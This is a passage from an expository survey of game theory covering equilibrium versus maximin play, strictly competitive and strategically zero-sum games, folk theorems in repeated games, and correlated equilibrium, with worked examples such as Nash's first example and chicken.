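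Suppose that this dimension is finite and that the payoffs are measurable, a technical condition that makes expected payoffs well defined. Then sup inf equals inf sup in the game and all of its subgames if and only if the game has no infinite triangular subgame. A subgame restricts each player to a subset of their strategies. It is infinite and triangular if we can list its rows as a₁, a₂, … and its columns as b₁, b₂, … so that the payoff at row aᵢ and column bⱼ is 1 exactly when i ≤ j. This is the game of naming the larger number.

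The theorem has to cover all subgames, because a game may contain the triangular pattern and still have a value. If player 1 gains the strategy ∞, for example, she always wins, so the new game has a value even though it contains the original game as a subgame.

The interesting half of the proof starts from a gap between sup inf and inf sup. Hanneke and colleagues have the players take turns choosing mixed strategies, each of which does well against everything the opponent has chosen so far. Because the VC dimension is finite, mixtures of a bounded number of pure strategies are enough. This leaves only finitely many possible tables of payoffs between the pure strategies in one player's mixture and those in the other's, so Ramsey's theorem gives an infinite subsequence in which the table depends only on which player chose later. Since the player who chooses later always does better, some position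 in the table holds a 1 when one player chooses later and a 0 when the other does. The pure strategies at that position form a triangular subgame.

Holzman later proved that the condition on the VC dimension is unnecessary, so every subgame of a 0/1 game has a value if and only if the game does not contain the larger number game. The players may still only be able to approach that value, as when Alice hides her integer from Bob.

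## From 1961: guarantee against equilibrium, and games in which they agree

In every finite two-player game, each player's maximin and minimax values are equal, but outside zero-sum games an equilibrium strategy may guarantee less than this value. A player may then have to choose between a safe strategy and an equilibrium strategy. But in some classes of games, one strategy can be both.

### Nash's first example

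The first example in Nash's 1951 paper separates the two ideas as cleanly as any game can. Each entry gives player 1's payoff and then player 2's:

| | α | β |
|---|---|---|
| a | 5, −3 | −4, 4 |
| b | −5, 5 | 3, −4 |

Player 1 wants to play a against α and b against β, while player 2 wants to play β against a and α against b, so the game has no equilibrium in pure strategies. In a mixed equilibrium, both players must be indifferent between their two strategies. If player 1 plays a with probability p, player 2 gets 5 − 8p from α and 8p − 4 from β. The two payoffs are equal at p = 9/16, where player 2 gets 1/2. If player 2 plays α with probability q, player 1 gets 9q − 4 from a and 3 − 8q from b. The two payoffs are equal at q = 7/17, where player 1 gets −5/17.

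Player 1's equilibrium probability therefore comes entirely from player 2's payoffs. Playing a with probability 9/16 holds him to 1/2, but it does not protect her, because it earns her 5/8 against α and only −15/16 against β. To protect herself, she has to look at her own payoffs, which are 10p − 5 against α and 3 − 7p against β. The lower of the two is highest at p = 8/17, where both are −5/17. The same split occurs for player 2:

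| | Equilibrium strategy | Its guarantee | Maximin strategy | Its guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | a with probability 9/16 | −15/16 | a with probability 8/17 | −5/17 |
| Player 2 | α with probability 7/17 | −5/17 | α with probability 1/2 | 1/2 |

Each maximin strategy guarantees exactly the equilibrium payoff. Player 2's equilibrium strategy makes both of player 1's rows earn −5/17, so any mixture of those rows, including her maximin strategy, earns −5/17 against it. Her maximin strategy earns the same amount against both columns, so that amount must be −5/17. This argument requires an equilibrium in which both players mix and a maximin strategy that earns the same against every column. In the drivers' game, by contrast, two of the equilibria have a payoff of 1, but no strategy guarantees more than 1/2.

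In a two-player zero-sum game, a mixture that maximizes your guaranteed payoff also minimizes the most your opponent can get. Here, those two goals require different mixtures.

### Equilibrium or maximin?

It is hard to see why player 1 should risk −15/16 for an equilibrium that pays −5/17 when she can be sure of −5/17 anyway. The mathematicians Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler raised this difficulty in *Some Thoughts on the Minimax Principle* (1972), which also casts doubt on minimax play in some zero-sum games with several moves. In their example, which Sorin works through, player 1 gets 2 at the top left, 1 at the bottom right and 0 elsewhere. Player 2 gets 1 wherever player 1 gets 0, and 0 otherwise. The only equilibrium pays 2/3 to player 1 and 1/2 to player 2. Their maximin strategies guarantee these amounts, but their equilibrium strategies guarantee only 1/2 and 1/3 respectively.

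Harsanyi called such games "unprofitable" and argued that rational players should use their maximin strategies in them. In his example, the equilibrium gives player 1 an average payoff of 3/2. Her maximin strategy guarantees that average, while her equilibrium strategy may yield as little as 2/5. Aumann and Maschler did not know what to recommend but leaned towards maximin. By 1985 Aumann was firmer, writing that "it is hard to see why the players would use their equilibrium strategies" (quoted in Hargreaves Heap and Seven, 2026, *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*).

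The usual reply is that maximin play is unstable once the other player expects it. If player 2 expects player 1 to play a with probability 8/17, he gets 21/17 from α and −4/17 from β, so he plays α. If she foresees this, she plays a for certain and gets 5. He would then switch to β, she would switch to b, and he would return to α. The equilibrium is the only pair of strategies from which neither player gains by switching alone. This matters if, like Nash in his thesis, we want a prediction that remains correct when the players know it.

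The reply is right about prediction but less useful for advice. Player 2 can profit from knowing that player 1 uses her maximin strategy, but he can't hurt her, since she gets −5/17 whatever he does. She can regret only the 5 she might have won by guessing his response. The equilibrium also gives her no positive reason to play a with probability 9/16, because all her strategies earn the same if he plays his part. Sorin concludes that an argument for equilibrium play needs something like a unique best reply. Experiments have not settled the question. According to Hargreaves Heap and Seven, John Morgan and Martin Sefton found in 2002 that people playing unprofitable games sometimes favour maximin and sometimes the equilibrium.

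Both sides of the dispute assume that the players do not cooperate. If player 2 always played α and player 1 tossed a fair coin, they would get 0 and 1 on average, more than either solution gives them. But player 1 would be tempted to play a every time, which would leave player 2 with −3. Eilon (1973), in *Further thoughts on the minimax principle*, argues that, in general, players need restraint and cooperation to do better than maximin in this way.

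### The advantage of going first

In a two-player zero-sum game, a player neither gains nor loses by having to announce her mixed strategy first. Leonardos and Melolidakis (2016), in *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games*, study other two-player games in which one player can commit to a mixed strategy and the other replies to it. In Nash's first example, player 1 could announce that she will play a with a probability just below 9/16. Player 2's best reply would be α, and she would get almost 5/8 instead of her equilibrium payoff of −5/17. If player 2 could go first, he would announce α with a probability just above 7/17, she would reply with a, and he would get almost 19/17 instead of 1/2. Each player would therefore like to be the one who commits.

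This is possible because player 2 replies in his own interest and does not try to hurt her. When her probability is 9/16, he is indifferent between α, which gives her 5/8, and β, which gives her −15/16, so she can make him prefer α by changing it slightly. Leonardos and Melolidakis prove that if a game has an equilibrium in which both players use all their pure strategies, a player can gain by committing unless her equilibrium strategy is also a maximin strategy. They assume that no mixed strategy has more pure best replies than the number of pure strategies it uses, which rules out coincidental ties.

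Player 1 thus gets three different answers in the same game, depending on whether she prepares for the worst, responds to the opponent's expected play, or commits to a strategy first and lets him respond. In a two-player zero-sum game, all three approaches give her the same payoff.

### What the players must know

Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, examine what knowledge would lead players to an equilibrium if a theory of rational play does not compel them to play one. They treat a mixed strategy as a belief, which they call a conjecture. Player 1 chooses a or b, and the probability 9/16 describes player 2's uncertainty about her choice.

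With two players, their conditions are that each player knows both payoff functions, knows that the other is rational, and knows the other's conjecture. The two conjectures then form an equilibrium. Suppose player 2's conjecture gives positive probability to some action of player 1's. Player 2 knows that player 1 is rational and knows her payoffs and her conjecture, so this action must be a best response to her conjecture. The same holds with the roles reversed, so each conjecture gives positive probability only to best responses to the other, which is what an equilibrium requires.

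In the dispute, suppose player 2 conjectures that player 1 will play a with her maximin probability, 8/17. If she knows this and knows that he is rational, she expects him to play α, and her only best response is a. But he gives b a probability of 9/17, so he can't know both that she is rational and that she expects α. Maximin play is therefore inconsistent with this much mutual knowledge, and only the conjectures 9/16 and 7/17 are consistent with it.

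However, the result does not require player 1 to play a with probability 9/16. If she expects player 2 to play α with probability 7/17, she is indifferent between a and b, so she may use her maximin lottery to choose between them. The conjectures can still be in equilibrium, as long as player 2 does not find out which lottery she uses.

Games with more than two players need stronger conditions. Two players may hold different conjectures about a third, and a player may treat two opponents' actions as correlated, as if the opponents shared a signal. Aumann and Brandenburger therefore add two assumptions. The players must have a common prior, meaning that their beliefs differ only because they have received different information. Their conjectures must also be common knowledge, so that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. One of their examples shows that the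 two-player conditions are not enough even if, for each player, all the others hold the same conjecture about that player. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since players can also reach an equilibrium by chance without knowing much.

### Strictly competitive games

A two-player zero-sum game has four convenient properties. Every equilibrium pays a player the same amount, equilibria are interchangeable, equilibrium strategies guarantee what the equilibrium pays, and linear programming can find an equilibrium. Several wider classes of games keep some or all of them:

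| Class of games | One payoff per player | Interchangeable equilibria | Guarantee | Linear programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictly competitive | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Almost strictly competitive | Yes | Among the safe equilibria | At some equilibrium | Yes |
| Strategically zero-sum | Not always | Yes | Not always | Yes |
| Zero-sum on a network | Not always | Not always | Not always | Yes |

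A two-player game is strictly competitive if, whenever the players move from one pair of mixed strategies to another, either both payoffs stay the same or one rises and the other falls. In every finite game of this kind, player 2's payoff is a positive multiple of minus player 1's payoff, plus a constant, so rescaling and shifting one player's payoffs makes the game zero-sum. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa relied on this result in 1957, and Aumann stated it explicitly in 1987, but none of them proved it. Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou found so much confusion about it that they gave two proofs in *A Note on Strictly Competitive Games* (2009).

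The definition has to cover mixed strategies. Take the game from the first section in which the row player gets 4, 3 and 5 in the top row and 6, 2 and 1 in the bottom row. Let the column player get 7 minus her payoff, except that he gets 0 where she gets 6. The players then rank all six outcomes in opposite orders. But if he plays the first column and she tosses a coin to choose her row, they get 5 and 1.5 on average, while the top right outcome gives them 5 and 2. She is indifferent between the two, but he prefers the second, so the game is not strictly competitive.

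One of the proofs by Adler and colleagues compares player 1's payoffs with player 2's losses, which are his payoffs with the sign reversed:

1. Rescale both tables so that the largest entry in each is 1 and the smallest is 0. The 1s must be in the same boxes in both tables, because otherwise moving to a box with a 1 in only one of them would violate strict competition. The same is true of the 0s.
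2. Suppose that the tables differ somewhere, and pick the box where the difference D is largest in size. Player 1's entry in this box is neither 0 nor 1.
3. Mix the strategies that lead to a 1 with those that lead to a 0, and adjust the probabilities until player 1's expected payoff equals her entry in the chosen box. By strict competition, player 2's expected loss then equals his entry in that box.
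4. The average difference between the tables under this mixture is therefore D. But the mixture gives positive probability to a box where the difference is 0, and no box has a difference larger in size than D, so the average must be smaller in size than D. This is a contradiction, so the tables are identical.

The proof would be much easier if the players' preferences were opposed over all lotteries on outcomes, but the assumption covers only the product distributions that independent players can produce. Khan, Pedersen and Schrittesser (2024), in *Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum*, extend the result to all two-player games with convex strategy sets and payoffs that are linear in each player's own strategy. They derive it briefly from the finite case. Any three strategy pairs belong to a finite game with at most three actions per player, and the finite result gives a multiple and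 a constant for that game. Two pairs with different payoffs determine both numbers, so the numbers are the same for every third pair.

Rescaling a player's payoffs and adding a constant does not change any best response. Strictly competitive games therefore keep all four properties, but they add almost nothing to the class of zero-sum games.

### Almost strictly competitive games

Aumann had defined a larger class, the almost strictly competitive games, in 1961. A twisted equilibrium is a pair of strategies at which neither player can lower the other's payoff by switching. A game is almost strictly competitive if its equilibria and twisted equilibria give the same payoffs and at least one pair of strategies is both kinds of equilibrium.

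Under the first condition, every equilibrium pays each player exactly her maximin value. At a twisted equilibrium, player 2's strategy minimizes player 1's payoff against the strategy she is playing, so player 1 gets exactly what her strategy guarantees, which is at most her maximin value. At an equilibrium she gets at least that value. The first condition says that the two kinds of equilibrium give the same payoffs, so both must pay her exactly that value, and the same argument applies to player 2.

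Because of the second condition, each player also has a single strategy that guarantees his own value and keeps the opponent from getting more than the opponent's value. For each player, these requirements form a system of linear inequalities that does not involve the other player's choice, so linear programming can find such strategies. Any such strategy for player 1 forms an equilibrium with any such strategy for player 2.

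Nash's Example 2, which has the form of the Prisoner's Dilemma, belongs to this class. Whatever the other player does, b and β are best for the player who chooses them and worst for the opponent, so (b, β) is the only equilibrium and the only twisted equilibrium. The game is not strictly competitive, since both players prefer (a, α). Nash's first example meets Aumann's first condition but fails the second. Its only twisted equilibrium consists of the two maximin strategies and gives the players −5/17 and 1/2, the same payoffs as the equilibrium, but no pair of strategies is both an equilibrium and a twisted equilibrium. This is the feature that caused the dispute, and Aumann's second condition excludes it.

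Even in this class, some equilibrium strategies may be unsafe. Suppose player 1 gets 0 and 1 in the first row and 0 and −1 in the second, while player 2 gets 0 and −2 in the first row and 0 and −1 in the second. Player 2 always prefers the first column, and against it both rows give player 1 her value of 0, so both are equilibrium strategies. But if he chose the second column by mistake, the second row would give her −1.

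### Strategically zero-sum games

*Strategically zero-sum games* (Moulin and Vial, 1978) introduced games that have the same strategic structure as a zero-sum game but different payoffs. We can build one from any two-player zero-sum game by multiplying each player's payoffs by a positive number and then giving each player a bonus that depends only on the other player's strategy. A player can't affect her own bonus, so she ranks her strategies as before, and the equilibria do not change.

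The Prisoner's Dilemma is such a game. Nash's Example 2, for instance, is a zero-sum game plus a bonus for each player. In the zero-sum game, player 1 gets 9 at (b, α), −9 at (a, β) and 0 at the other two outcomes. Each player's bonus is 1 if the other chooses the first strategy and −1 if the other chooses the second. The conflict lies entirely in the zero-sum game, and the possible gains from cooperation lie entirely in the bonuses, but neither player controls his own bonus.

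Nash's first example also has this structure, and the bonus accounts for the missing guarantee. If we add 25/16 to player 1's payoffs whenever player 2 plays β, her payoffs become 5 and −39/16 in the first row and −5 and 73/16 in the second. Player 2's payoffs are a positive multiple of the negatives of these numbers, plus an amount that depends only on player 1's row. In the zero-sum game with the new payoffs, playing a with probability 9/16 is optimal for player 1 and guarantees her 5/8. Removing the 25/16 does not change the best responses, but it lowers this strategy's payoff against β from 5/8 to −15/16.

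Since the equilibria are those of a zero-sum game, they are always interchangeable. But a player's payoff can differ between equilibria, because different equilibrium strategies of the opponent may bring different bonuses. Nash's Example 4 consists only of bonuses, and its equilibrium payoffs range from 0 to 1. *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games* (2016) shows that two-player games of this kind typically have only one equilibrium, so each player has a single equilibrium payoff.

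To use linear programming, we first have to find the underlying zero-sum game. *Two Algorithms for Computing Exact and Approximate Nash Equilibria in Bimatrix Games* (2019) reports that Moulin and Vial's characterisation of the class lets us do this in a number of steps proportional to m³n³ for a game with m rows and n columns. Moulin and Vial proved that the class consists of exactly the games in which letting the players coordinate through a broad range of random signals cannot improve on any equilibrium that uses every pure strategy.

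### Zero-sum games on a network

With more than two players, even zero-sum games may lack all four properties. Cai, Candogan and colleagues (2016), in *Zero-sum Polymatrix Games*, make linear programming usable again by limiting how the players interact. Each player is a point in a network and plays a two-player game with each of her neighbours, using the same strategy in every game. Her payoff is the sum of her payoffs from these games. All the players' payoffs must always sum to zero, but the payoffs in a single two-player game need not.

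In one of their examples, each evader chooses an exit and each inspector checks one exit in their own area. An evader wins 1 if nobody checks the chosen exit, and otherwise the inspector who checked it wins 1. The payoffs always add up to the number of evaders, so subtracting that number from one player's payoff makes the game zero-sum.

The linear program has a probability for each pure strategy of each player and a number wᵢ for each player i:

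minimise w₁ + … + wₙ, where each wᵢ is at least what any pure strategy of player i earns against the others' mixed strategies

For any choice of mixed strategies, each wᵢ is at least player i's actual payoff, and the payoffs add up to zero, so the sum of the w's is never negative. It is zero exactly when every player already gets the best payoff available, which means the strategies form an equilibrium. Nash's theorem shows that the sum can reach zero, and Cai and colleagues also prove this by linear programming duality, without a fixed-point theorem.

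The constraints are linear because each payoff is the sum of a player's results against each opponent separately, so it contains no product of two opponents' probabilities. For the same reason, a player's opponents gain nothing from a shared signal, and her maximin and minimax values are equal. The three-coin game does not have this structure, because player 1's payoff depends on whether her opponents match each other.

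The other properties can fail even in small networks. Suppose that player a can only show Head, and that a wins 1 from b if their coins match and loses 1 to b otherwise. Players b and c play the same game, with b as the player who wants to match. If a and c show Head, b gets 0 whatever he does. In equilibrium b can therefore show Tail, with payoffs of −1, 0 and 1 to a, b and c, or toss his coin, with payoffs of 0 for everyone. Player c's maximin strategy is to toss a coin, but c never does this in equilibrium, because b would respond by showing Tail to beat a, and c would then do better by always showing Head.

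Interchangeability fails when three players, a, b and c, stand in a ring and each wants to match the next. All showing Head is an equilibrium, and so is all showing Tail. But if a shows Tail while b and c show Head, c loses 2 and could win 2 by switching to Tail, so this combination is not an equilibrium. The equilibria still form a convex set because they are the solutions of a linear program, but combining players' strategies from different equilibria may not give another equilibrium.

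### The cost of maximin play in positive-sum games

Outside these classes, Hargreaves Heap and Seven ask whether people who treat every game as zero-sum, and so always play maximin, harm themselves in positive-sum games, where both players can gain. They compare the payoffs two maximin players get against each other with those two equilibrium players get. This differs from comparing guarantees, because a maximin strategy often earns more than it guarantees.

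In one of their examples, both players choose from x, y and z, and the game is symmetric. The table gives the row player's payoffs:

| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| y | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| z | 8 | 4 | 3 |

In the only equilibrium, both players choose x, y and z with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and each gets 5.75. The maximin strategy chooses y with probability 5/8 and z with probability 3/8. It guarantees 5.5, but two players who use it against each other get 6.125 each. When a maximin player meets an equilibrium player, the maximin player gets 5.75 and the equilibrium player gets 5.625. In a population of only these two types, the maximin players do better, and equilibrium players can't invade a population of maximin players.

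The restriction to two types matters because the best reply to the maximin strategy is to play y every time, which earns 7.625, so people who always played y could invade. But meeting them would not hurt the maximin players, who would get 6.5.

Hargreaves Heap and Seven also prove how general the comparison is. For any equilibrium of any finite two-player game, we can add amounts to each player's payoffs that depend only on the opponent's action, so that best responses and the equilibrium payoffs stay the same and every maximin strategy guarantees the equilibrium payoff. To prove this, they pick one of each player's best responses to the opponent's equilibrium strategy and adjust the payoffs so that it earns the equilibrium payoff against every action.

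If we subtract 90/17 from player 1's payoffs under α in Nash's first example and add 63/17 under β, row a earns −5/17 in both columns. Player 2 plays α with probability 7/17, so the changes cancel on average and player 1's equilibrium payoff stays the same. She still plays a with probability 9/16 in equilibrium, but her safe strategy is now to play a for certain. Two games can therefore have all the same best responses but different safe strategies.

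Two maximin players can also both get strictly more than they would at any equilibrium. This never happens when each player has only two pure strategies, but there are games where it does once one player has at least three and the other at least two. Conversely, an equilibrium can give both players more than any pair of maximin strategies, even when each has only two pure strategies. There are games of both kinds in which the ranking holds after any small enough change to the payoffs. Among symmetric games with three strategies per player, where only the order of the payoffs matters, Hargreaves Heap and Seven find that neither maximin nor equilibrium play is better on balance.

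These results compare fixed rules, so they do not show that a player who knows her opponent's strategy should ignore it. They also do not measure how often real positive-sum situations resemble the favourable examples, and they apply only to players who protect themselves. If both players instead choose the strategies that minimize each other's best payoff, neither gets more than they would at any equilibrium. In the game above, two such players get 4.5 each.

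## 1974–1989: threats in repeated games and correlated play

Two people who play a game only once have little reason to minimise each other's best payoff, unless the game is zero-sum. If they expect to play again, the threat of doing so can change how they play now. A player's minimax value is the lowest payoff that the others can threaten to hold them to, so it sets a lower limit on the payoffs that repeated play can sustain.

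### The folk theorem

Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, consider a finite game that the same players repeat for ever. After every round, all of them see what everyone did. A payoff in the next round is worth only δ times as much to them as the same payoff now, where δ is between 0 and 1. A player who gets u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on has an average payoff of

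(1 − δ)(u₁ + δu₂ + δ²u₃ + …)

which is simply u if she gets u in every round.

In equilibrium, a player's average payoff is never below her minimax value. From the others' strategies and the play so far, she can work out how they will randomise in the next round, and a best response earns her at least that value. The folk theorem is nearly the converse. Take any payoffs that the players could reach together, using a public lottery if necessary, in which everyone gets more than their minimax value. If the discount factor δ is close enough to 1, some equilibrium of the repeated game has these average payoffs.

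In the proof, everyone plays the joint strategy that produces the payoffs until one player deviates. The others then hold the deviator to the minimax value forever. Deviating brings a gain in one round and a loss in every later round, and a patient player cares more about the losses.

In Nash's Example 2, a form of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 1 at (a, α) and −1 at (b, β). The pair (b, β) is the only equilibrium of a single round, and −1 is each player's minimax value. If the game is repeated and both players switch to (b, β) forever once either deviates from (a, α), a player who deviates gets 10 once and −1 in every later round. With discount factor δ, this is a discounted average of 10 − 11δ, which is no better than 1 if δ is at least 9/11. Two sufficiently patient players can therefore stay at (a, α) in equilibrium.

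They can also play (b, β) in every round, or settle on a great many payoffs in between, so the folk theorem worsens Nash's problem of choosing among equilibria. Two-player zero-sum games are the exception, because the players can never both get more than their minimax values.

The players must also not know which round will be the last. If they do, they have no reason to cooperate in that round, so they have none in the round before it, and so on back to the first. Fudenberg and Maskin show that this argument can fail if there is a small probability that each player is irrational in a suitable way. In a long enough two-player game, equilibrium payoffs can then come close to any payoffs above the minimax values.

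### Threats that players would carry out

Punishing someone for ever may hurt the punishers too, and they might prefer to forgive. A subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out empty threats by requiring that the strategies still form an equilibrium after every possible history, including histories in which somebody has deviated. The threat in Example 2 passes this test because (b, β) is itself an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Maskin give a game in which threats are more costly:

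| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| C | 1, 1 | 0, −2 |
| D | −2, 0 | −1, −1 |

Each player does better with C whatever the other does, and can limit the other's payoff to 0 by playing D. Suppose they try to average 1/2 each by using a public lottery that selects (C, C) with probability 3/4 and (D, D) with probability 1/4. A player who plays C when the lottery selects (D, D) gains 1. If the other punishes with D while the deviator keeps playing C, the punisher gets −2 per round and the deviator gets 0. The punisher will go through with this only if threatened with an even longer punishment, which in turn requires a longer one to enforce it, and so on without end. When players discount the future, these ever longer punishments eventually stop being severe enough.

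For two players, the solution is to make both take part in the punishment. After any deviation, both play D for one round and then return to the lottery. At the start of this round, each player's average payoff is V = −(1 − δ) + δ/2. A player who plays C instead gets 0 in that round but restarts the punishment, for an average of δV. Playing D is therefore best as long as V is not negative, that is, when δ is at least 2/3. A player faces the same choice when the lottery first selects (D, D), so this condition also deters the original deviation. Fudenberg and Maskin prove the folk theorem for subgame-perfect equilibria of every two-player game in a similar way, with a punishment of suitable length.

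The result can fail with three players. Suppose three players each show a coin, and each gets 1 if all three coins match and 0 if they don't. Any two players can hold the third to 0 by showing different sides, so each player's minimax value is 0. But no subgame-perfect equilibrium gives less than 1/4. In any round, at least two players show heads with probability at least 1/2, or at least two show it with probability at most 1/2. The remaining player can therefore match both of them with probability at least 1/4. Let m be the lowest average payoff in any subgame-perfect equilibrium. By deviating in the first round, that player can get at least (1 − δ)/4 + δm. So m must be at least (1 − δ)/4 + δm, which means m is at least 1/4.

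The punishers here suffer exactly as much as the deviator, and nobody can reward them without rewarding the deviator too. Fudenberg and Maskin exclude such cases by requiring that the payoffs above the minimax values fill a region with as many dimensions as there are players. Each punisher can then receive a slightly higher payoff once the punishment is over. Later rewards also support punishments that require a mixed strategy. The other players see which action a punisher took but not the lottery behind it, so they adjust the rewards to make the punisher indifferent among the actions in the mixture.

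### Independent punishers and secret signals

With three or more players, the lowest payoff that the others can force on a player depends on whether they can coordinate in secret. Fudenberg and Maskin allow lotteries that everyone can see, which do not make punishments harsher because the punished player sees the result and can respond to it. They note that a hidden lottery could push the payoff lower, but rule it out. Under their assumptions, the lowest payoff is the player's minimax value against opponents who randomise independently. If the punishers always share a signal that the punished player can't see, the lowest payoff is the correlated minimax value, which equals the player's maximin value.

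In the three-coin game where player 1 wants the coins not to match, these limits are 3/4 and 1/2. Gossner and Hörner show that the punishers may obtain the secret they need from how they observe the game. Suppose each player receives a report of the others' actions that is almost always accurate. The reports to players 2 and 3 come in one of two equally likely versions, and both players almost always receive the same one. They can both show Head after one version and Tail after the other. Player 1 can't tell which version they received, so she gets little more than 1/2. Her limit does not return to 3/4 as the errors in the reports shrink toward zero, although it would if the reports could contain nothing except the others' actions.

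Players 2 and 3 can also create a shared secret from public information. Suppose that after each round all three players learn only whether players 2 and 3 showed the same side, and that player 1 doesn't see her payoffs during the game. Players 2 and 3 can toss separate coins until they match, then keep showing that side forever. Each can infer the other's side from their own, but player 1 knows only that they match. She gets 1/2 on average from then on. Gossner and Hörner's strategy for this case uses each match only once and gains less.

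In other games, the punishers may have to give up some of their current payoff to create a secret for later rounds. In *Secret Correlation in Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, Gossner and Tomala (2007) work out the best way for a team to make this trade-off in one class of games.

### Correlated equilibrium

Private signals can help players as well as hurt them. Robert Aumann introduced correlated equilibrium in 1974 to describe what players can achieve in a single game when their choices may depend on related signals. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, gives a simpler definition that is practically equivalent. Imagine a mediator who draws an action for each player from a joint distribution p that everyone knows. The mediator tells each player only that player's own action, and nobody has to follow the recommendation. The distribution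 p is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying while the others obey. For every player i and any two of her actions a and b, this requires

Σ p(a, s₋ᵢ) [uᵢ(a, s₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(b, s₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0

where the sum runs over all combinations s₋ᵢ of the other players' actions. Hearing the recommendation a tells player i something about what the others heard, and the condition requires that a still be a best response after she takes this into account.

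A Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which p is a product distribution, so a player's recommendation gives no information about the other players' recommendations. The conditions for correlated equilibrium are linear in p, so the correlated equilibria of a game form a convex set.

The standard example is chicken. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or drive on:

| | Swerve | Drive on |
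|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Drive on | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

The game has two Nash equilibria in pure strategies, in which one driver swerves and the other drives on. In the third equilibrium, each driver independently swerves with probability 2/3. A driver then gets an expected payoff of 6 · 2/3 + 2 · 1/3 = 14/3 from swerving and 7 · 2/3 = 14/3 from driving on, and the cars crash with probability 1/9.

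Suppose a mediator picks each of the three crash-free outcomes with probability 1/3. A driver who hears "drive on" knows that the other will swerve, so obeying earns 7 and disobeying earns 6. A driver who hears "swerve" thinks the other is equally likely to swerve or drive on, so obeying earns (6 + 2)/2 = 4 on average and disobeying earns (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5. Both drivers therefore obey, and each gets (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5 on average.

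No lottery over the Nash equilibria can give both drivers 5, because their payoffs add up to 9 at the first two equilibria and 28/3 at the third. A public lottery couldn't replace the mediator either, because if both drivers knew that it had selected "both swerve", each would drive on. The mediator can raise each driver's payoff to 5.25 by choosing "both swerve" with probability 1/2 and each of the other two safe outcomes with probability 1/4. A driver who hears "swerve" is then indifferent between obeying and driving on, so the mediator can't make "both swerve" any more likely.

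No correlated equilibrium of the one-shot game has both drivers always swerve, but an equilibrium of the repeated game can. Each driver's minimax value is 2, which the other imposes by driving on. If one driver deviates from (6, 6) by driving on, the two can switch permanently to the equilibrium in which the deviator swerves and gets 2. The deviator gets 7 once and 2 in every later round, for a discounted average of 7 − 5δ. This is no more than the 6 from swerving if the discount factor δ is at least 1/5, so both drivers then keep swerving.

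A Nash equilibrium pays each player at least her minimax value, but a correlated equilibrium guarantees only her maximin value, which can be lower. She can always secure the maximin value by ignoring the mediator. In the three-coin game, suppose the mediator tells players 2 and 3 to show the same side, chosen at random, and picks player 1's side by a separate toss. Player 1 learns nothing about the others' side, so she has no reason to disobey. If player 2 or player 3 disobeyed alone, the three coins would never match, so they obey too. Player 1 gets 1/2, whereas every Nash equilibrium pays her at least 3/4. In a two-player zero-sum game, however, both players can secure their values whatever the mediator does, so every correlated equilibrium pays the value of the game.

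Aumann also proved that rational players can reach a correlated equilibrium without a mediator. If players begin with the same beliefs, receive different information, and always choose an action that maximises their expected payoff given what they know, the distribution of their actions is a correlated equilibrium. The players' own information takes the place of the mediator's recommendations. Unlike the conditions that Aumann and Brandenburger later gave for Nash equilibrium, this result does not require players to know one another's conjectures.

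### Hart and Schmeidler's proof

Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, so Nash's theorem implies that every finite game has a correlated equilibrium. Hart and Schmeidler gave a direct proof using linear duality in *Existence of Correlated Equilibria* (1989). Von Stengel's *Correlated Equilibria* presents this proof using a two-player zero-sum game between the mediator and an adversary.

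1. *The auxiliary game.* The mediator picks an action for every player. The adversary picks one player i and two of her actions, a and b, which stand for the deviation "play b when told a". If the mediator has picked a for player i, the adversary pays the mediator whatever player i would lose by switching to b. If player i would gain, the mediator pays the adversary that amount. If the mediator has picked some other action for player i, nobody pays anything.
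2. *Guaranteeing zero.* If the mediator draws the actions from a distribution p, the expected payment for the deviation from a to b is the left-hand side of the condition for a correlated equilibrium. So p guarantees the mediator at least 0 exactly when it is a correlated equilibrium. The mediator can't guarantee more than 0, because the adversary may choose the same action for a and b.
3. *Changing the order.* By von Neumann's theorem, the mediator can guarantee 0 without knowing the adversary's mixed strategy if she can always get 0 when she does know it. It is therefore enough to find a reply to each mixed strategy of the adversary.
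4. *The reply.* Let yᵢ(a, b) be the probability that the adversary picks the deviation from a to b by player i. For each player, the mediator looks for probabilities xᵢ that satisfy, for every action a,

   xᵢ(a) Σ_b yᵢ(a, b) = Σ_c xᵢ(c) yᵢ(c, a)

If people are spread over player i's actions in the proportions xᵢ, and a share yᵢ(a, b) of those at a moves to b at every step, the equation means that as many people leave each action as arrive there.
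5. *The result.* The mediator draws each player's action independently from xᵢ. For any fixed actions of the others, player i's payoff uᵢ(a, s₋ᵢ) enters the expected payment once for each person leaving a and once, with the opposite sign, for each person arriving. These amounts cancel, so the expected payment is 0.

The probabilities in step 4 always exist. Wherever the crowd starts, we can average its distribution over the first n steps. One more step changes this average by at most 2/n in total, so as n grows, the averages have a limit point that a step doesn't change. This limit point is a fixed point of a linear map, so the argument does not need Brouwer's or Kakutani's theorem.

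In chicken, the mediator receives these amounts in the auxiliary game:

| | Driver 1: swerve → drive on | Driver 1: drive on → swerve | Driver 2: swerve → drive on | Driver 2: drive on → swerve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both swerve | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Only driver 1 swerves | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Only driver 2 swerves | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Neither swerves | 0 | −2 | 0 | −2 |

If the mediator plays the first three rows with equal probability, its expected payoff is 1/3 against each of the four deviations, so this mixture is a correlated equilibrium in which both drivers strictly prefer to obey.

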